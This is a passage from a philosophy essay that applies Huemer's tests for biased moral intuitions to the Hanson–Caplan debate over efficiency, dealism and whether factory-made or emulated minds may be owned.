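Huemer is mainly concerned with systematic errors. He accepts that evolution, culture, emotion and self-interest distort moral judgement, but he thinks each pushes it in a predictable direction. People can therefore discount the intuitions that these influences would produce. He recommends relying on a large set of intuitions that fit together rather than on any single one. He distrusts intuitions that are specific to one culture, praise its practices above those of others, favour behaviour that helps people reproduce, or favour the person who has them.

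Huemer illustrates how unreliable intuitions can be useful together by imagining six witnesses to a robbery. Two report the same number plate for the getaway car, and the other four each report a different one. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the two who agree are almost certainly right. If the witnesses were guessing at random, the chance of two agreeing on the same wrong six-character plate would be about one in 145 million. The inference works only if the witnesses haven't conferred. People who grow up in the same culture shape one another's intuitions, so Huemer needs his other tests as well.

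The belief that nobody may own a person does fairly well on these tests. It fits what people think about kidnapping and forced labour, and it doesn't favour the humans who hold it, since many of them could profit from owning minds. But it reflects well on modern societies and badly on many earlier ones, which by Huemer's standards counts against it. The belief that existing humans should decide which minds to create does worse, because it protects its holders from competition.

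Huemer also warns that people tend to judge very general principles by typical cases and overlook unusual ones, though he thinks such principles are less prone to emotional and cultural bias. For example, it seems obvious that an effect wouldn't have happened without its cause, until we consider his case of two hired killers who fire at the same man. The first bullet to arrive kills him, but if it hadn't been fired, the other would have killed him anyway. Efficiency may likewise seem obvious only while people are thinking about typical cases such as pencils and itches.

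Huemer has the most confidence in formal principles, such as transitivity, the rule that whatever is better than a second option is also better than anything that second option beats. Another is that if two acts are each wrong, doing both is wrong. This second principle creates a problem for rights. Suppose one act would take one unit of well-being from Rosa and give Sam two, while another would take one from Sam and give Rosa two. A rule against harming one person to give another a slightly larger benefit forbids each act. The principle then implies that doing both is wrong, even though together they leave both people one unit better off. Hanson's policy of accepting many efficient decisions at once offsets losses with gains in the same way.

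Caplan suggests on Econlib that hypothetical consent solves such problems, and Rosa and Sam would presumably both agree to the pair of acts. His answer doesn't help a firm that wants to own a mind, unless the firm also makes up for the mind's loss of freedom.

Huemer thinks that intuitions, properly screened, might even support utilitarianism, which Caplan calls "utterly crazy". In Huemer's *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, the two disagree about a conclusion Huemer draws from the principle that nobody should cause enormous suffering for minor benefits. Caplan would rather trust his judgement about the particular case. If two friends with the same method can disagree about that, the method is unlikely to settle what people may do to created minds.

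### Asking the created minds

If reproduction biases human judgement about birth debts, people could ask factory-made minds instead. Hanson's complaint that Caplan ignores other people's intuitions is a good reason to ask them. But Hanson pointed out on Overcoming Bias that a factory could build gratitude into a mind's core values.

Suppose a firm makes 990 owned minds that approve of being owned, and a charity makes 10 free minds that find ownership monstrous. A poll of all 1,000 would find 99% in favour of ownership, but the result could be reversed if the charity had the larger budget. The 990 minds aren't like Huemer's independent witnesses, because the firm that benefits from their approval also shaped it. If they are copies of one design, their agreement is closer to one witness's testimony repeated 990 times.

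Some answers would still be informative. If a factory designed its minds to approve of their debts and they complained anyway, the complaint would be good evidence because it went against their design. Emulations' answers might be better evidence than those of minds built from scratch, since emulations' wants come from a human life before the scan, although an owner could still choose whom to copy.

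Somebody would also have to decide how to combine the answers, and the two principles imply different methods. An economist would ask how much each mind would pay, so minds that owned nothing would have no influence. A believer in self-ownership would let each mind decide only for itself, so 990 contented slaves could not vote to enslave the other 10.

### Is efficiency only advice?

Hanson can also answer the charge of arbitrariness by denying that efficiency is a theory of right and wrong, as he did in *Efficient Isn't Moral* on Overcoming Bias. There he also suggested that people like to blur the difference between what they want and what is moral. Our distant ancestors, he wrote, preferred to pretend that the two were the same when they discussed attacking their neighbours. In the debate, he treated liberty as a rule of thumb for finding good deals. He thought it was a pretty good rule,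 much better than doing whatever the tallest person suggests, but not always right.

Hanson later called this approach "dealism". Overcoming Bias' *Dealism, Futarchy, and Hypocrisy* explains that advisers can help a group move towards Pareto-optimal outcomes. Preference utilitarians say that it is morally good to give people what they want, but a dealist doesn't have to make that claim. Hanson could therefore advise Hannibal and the slave trader without saying that their deal was right. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2012), he also noticed that academics with a scientific or technical style tended to prefer talking about deals, while those with a humanities style preferred morals. If so, training may explain why some people favor efficiency, much as reproduction may explain why people dislike birth debts.

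Caplan (2010) argued that efficiency helps people who want the efficient outcome and hurts people who don't, contrary to the claim that it gets "us all" more of what we want. Hanson answered that gains and losses tend to cancel out over many decisions, and Caplan replied that some people will still prefer the status quo. One of Caplan's readers pointed out that win-win deals presuppose property rights, because otherwise a deal could always include taking the property, or the lives, of a minority.

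Owned minds could easily be such a minority. Hanson concedes in his essay on dealism that once nobody can gain without someone else losing, choosing among the remaining outcomes is a zero-sum contest. Those outcomes can include both a world where a mind owns itself and a world where its maker owns it, so a dealist can't advise which to choose.

In the debate, Hanson had said that a neutral adviser shouldn't tell people to want something other than what they do want. In *Who Should Exist?*, however, he went beyond advice. He wrote that a mind that wants to exist and can pay its way "should actually exist", that the market's distribution of existence, control and wealth would be "good for all the usual reasons", and that preventing it would be selfish aggression.

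*Efficient Isn't Moral* makes the accusation of aggression harder to defend, because it counts people's moral offence as a cost. If a new mind would bring a net gain of $5,000, and 10,000 people would each pay $1 to prevent it from starting life in debt, then stopping the factory is more efficient by $5,000. The same arithmetic favours the six trillion Nazis in Caplan's example. As an adviser, Hanson can only ask how much the 10,000 people's objection is worth to them, not dismiss them as arrogant.

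Hanson's best reply is that "should" was conditional. He wrote the passage about aggression "wearing my efficient economist hat", so he may have meant only that leaving a self-supporting mind unmade wastes a possible deal. His post *Am I a Moralist?* supports this reading. Econlib (2015) had praised him as a moralist and said his proposed deals always failed the market test. Hanson replied that most acts have some moral effect, so anyone who argues well about what to do is a moralist in a broad sense. He denied being one in the narrow sense, because he looks for considerations that appeal to people on both sides of a dispute.

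He could add that he sometimes speaks for himself. In the debate, he distinguished between being an adviser and being one person among many, who may join a fight to get what he wants. If he wants new creatures to have what he called the "exquisite treasure" of existence, he is free to say so.

This reply makes Hanson consistent but weakens his case against the libertarians. As an adviser, he can tell people what they would lose by banning owned minds, but they can still choose the ban. His own wish about new minds is one person's preference, as is the libertarian's wish that nobody be born in debt. To show that the libertarian is wrong, Hanson would have to treat efficiency as a moral claim, and he would then need an answer to the case of the slave trader's orphans.
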